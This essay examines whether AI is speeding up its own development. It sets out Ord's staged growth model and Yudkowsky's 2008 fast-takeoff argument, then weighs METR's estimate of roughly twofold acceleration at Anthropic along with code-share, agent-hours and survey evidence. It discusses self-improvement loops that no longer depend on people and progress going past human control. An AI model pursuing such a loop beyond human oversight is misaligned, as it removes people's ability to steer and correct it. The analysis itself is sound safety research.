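Ord combines the floor on round length and the ceiling on capability into a sequence of stages. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first stage. Finally, it levels off as the AI approaches its ceiling.

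The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear, and if ideas quickly become scarce, it could be slower still. An AI might also reach its maximum capability before its rounds reach their minimum length, and then the fast exponential phase would never happen.

Ord concludes that early data can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Whether growth is singular depends on all future rounds, and strong growth later can make up for weak growth now. An elasticity above 1 over a few years is therefore only some evidence for singular growth, which remains possible even if the elasticity is below 1.

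### What this does to the 2008 argument

Ord's theorem mainly undermines the strict definition of an intelligence explosion as growth to infinity. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI leave everyone else behind in weeks or hours, but the length of each round still limits how quickly that could happen. Twenty doublings in a week require one about every eight hours. A company that trains each new model for three months would not finish one round in that week.

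Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improved itself by editing its code, so its rounds could have been much shorter. Deep learning replaced the edit with a training run, which made the rounds longer. If AIs can improve greatly through better scaffolding, more efficient operation or brief post-training, the rounds could become short again, and Davidson allows that this might make a very fast takeoff possible without new models. The experiments with self-rewriting agents suggest that such gains are real but shrink quickly while the underlying model stays the same.

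A rise over months or years could still be very large. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded a month before his paper, he called an explosion credible but unlikely, mainly because he thought AI research might still need breakthroughs that AI couldn't supply. He also said that the shape of the curve could matter less than where it flattens out. Five years of progress in one year might produce a technology people could manage, or it might go past the point where they could control it.

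## Whether AI companies' research is already speeding up

Ord considered what would happen if AI made research ten times as fast. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. This is the best direct evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But the estimate covers about one year at one company, and outsiders can't see much of what it is based on.

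### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

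The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is probably an underestimate.

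METR estimated that progress was "around twice" as fast, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this estimate to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

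A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI help, such as buying more chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without the extra AI help, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

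This is the least certain part of the assessment. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and it attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human research, not to AI. A company could get better evidence by giving its newest model to some research teams several months before the others and comparing the teams' progress.

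Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material might not have settled the matter anyway, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

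Anthropic had been more cautious in its public report in August, which described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

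Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast by a well-informed company and doesn't add a second measurement to METR's.

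### Why more code doesn't mean equally fast progress

The best-known figures from inside AI companies measure how much of their code AI writes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. By November the share was above 90 per cent, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

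Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting the results. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, but giving it instructions, checking its work and writing the rest still take her 10 hours. She does 40 hours' work in 30, so she is a third faster. If staff account for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest, making every researcher a third faster raises total effort by only about 10 per cent. The company could truthfully report any of these three figures. AI can also speed up progress without writing any code, for example by persuading a researcher not to run a useless experiment.

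Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line was worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under standard economic models. In one such model, code and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, so output is the square root of their product. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the output.

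Not all of Kwa's colleagues accepted this, and the assumption about the value of each line is doubtful. If code takes little effort to produce, people write it for less important purposes. One reader of Kwa's note said that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. In a case like that, the amount of code would grow much faster than the number of useful results. METR (2026) had made the same general point in July, when it listed lines of code among the measures that are hard to translate into research productivity.

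OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June, agents across its research organisation worked fewer hours than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and someone in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

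However, an agent's working day is not equivalent to a person's. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human. The work an agent does complete may also go unused.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence relates more directly to research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. Researchers asked fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours because few people came. Agents' success rate also rose for tasks of every length that OpenAI examined. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

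OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of people's time. It did not say how much faster its research had become. In November OpenAI began reporting its own version of the Epoch index along with its figures on code and experiments, which should eventually allow a comparison with Anthropic.

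### Surveys and experiments with developers

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, which makes staff surveys unreliable. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raised similar doubts about the later survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain, and asked Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long staff had spent answering it.

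METR's own experiment shows how wrong such answers can be. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

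Newer results suggest that AI now saves developers time, as one would expect from better tools. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from its first study who took part again needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI, and these were likely the tasks where it helped most.

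These experiments tested ordinary software development with tools that are now out of date, so we can't use them to estimate how much faster an Anthropic researcher works in late 2026. But they do give good reason to distrust unchecked reports of gains. They also show that such reports are getting harder to check because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

### What AI researchers expect

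*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about where automated research might lead. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration METR describes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 mentioned technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power.

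They disagreed more about the route to automated research. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove people from the process. The idle Claude sessions suggest that humans are already becoming the bottleneck.

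Company researchers may be right because they see new systems first. Some said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics face different pressures, and one said that a colleague who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The sample can't show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and referrals. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

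A year later, 22 authors warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. They urged governments to find out how far this automation has gone and to develop ways of slowing it down if necessary. The 22 included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Clark of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft also signed.

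Their most striking figure comes from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which estimated that in three fields of AI research, each doubling of research effort had brought between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. If AI did all the research, these returns held and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. These estimated returns are higher than the value of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues used, and are very uncertain. The authors say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need, but are probably getting close.

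The list of names shows that leading researchers now take the possibility seriously. It is much weaker as additional evidence, because the authors rely largely on company figures and growth models that others can examine for themselves. Several work for AI companies, which might gain from making their products sound powerful, though that motive doesn't fit all of them equally well. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped for a slowdown.

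### How much this supports the 2008 claim

METR found that a company's research sped up over about a year, with people still choosing its direction. This looks more like Christiano's gradual takeoff, in which weaker AI speeds up progress before stronger AI arrives, than Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI rewriting itself would leave everyone behind within weeks or hours. It also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would pass quickly from hardly improving itself to an intelligence explosion, since a stage in between has now lasted for months.

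But his claim was mainly about what happens once the loop no longer depends on people, and no company has reached that stage. If Claude sessions spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human, removing that wait could make them up to five times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because agents would still have to wait for experiments and companies can already run many sessions at once. Even so, the current pace may be a poor guide to how fast research would go without human involvement.

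The pace of progress can also double without a runaway loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at roughly the time when companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The pace then held steady rather than doubling again. Since September 2024, Epoch AI reports, the best score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Nearly all of METR's baseline period comes after this speed-up, so the doubling at Anthropic came on top of it.

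Growth in a total can also speed up because its fastest-growing part comes to make up more of it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. A capability index could likewise rise faster if the tasks on which AI improves quickly came to make up most of the score.

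### What would show that the pace is still rising

The table shows three ways progress might continue after a year at twice the old pace. One unit is the progress a company used to make in a year.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Steady faster pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Pace that doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

All three are the same in the first year, and METR had only about a year of data. One more year would probably be enough to tell them apart, even if the estimates remained as rough as METR's, whose confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the central figure. A measured pace of 4 would then mean a true pace between about 3.2 and 5.9, and a measured pace of 2 would mean one between about 1.6 and 2.9, so the two ranges would not overlap. If the pace rose by only 25 per cent a year, it would take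 about three more years for the ranges to separate.

To compare these patterns fairly, researchers should say in advance what each predicts. Epoch AI does something similar. It fits several curves to past scores, including a straight line and one that heads for infinity, and checks how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models. The tests also need to stay hard enough that models don't get near-perfect scores.

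Anthropic has also been adding chips and staff, so a rising pace would not by itself show that the acceleration could sustain itself. The evidence would be stronger if the pace kept rising after the company stopped adding them. A company could learn something sooner by measuring how much each new model speeds up its research, and whether each point on the index brings a gain of more than about 15 per cent, which is roughly what a self-sustaining loop requires. If the gain per point shrinks from one model to the next, the pace will probably level off, as it did after 2024. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.
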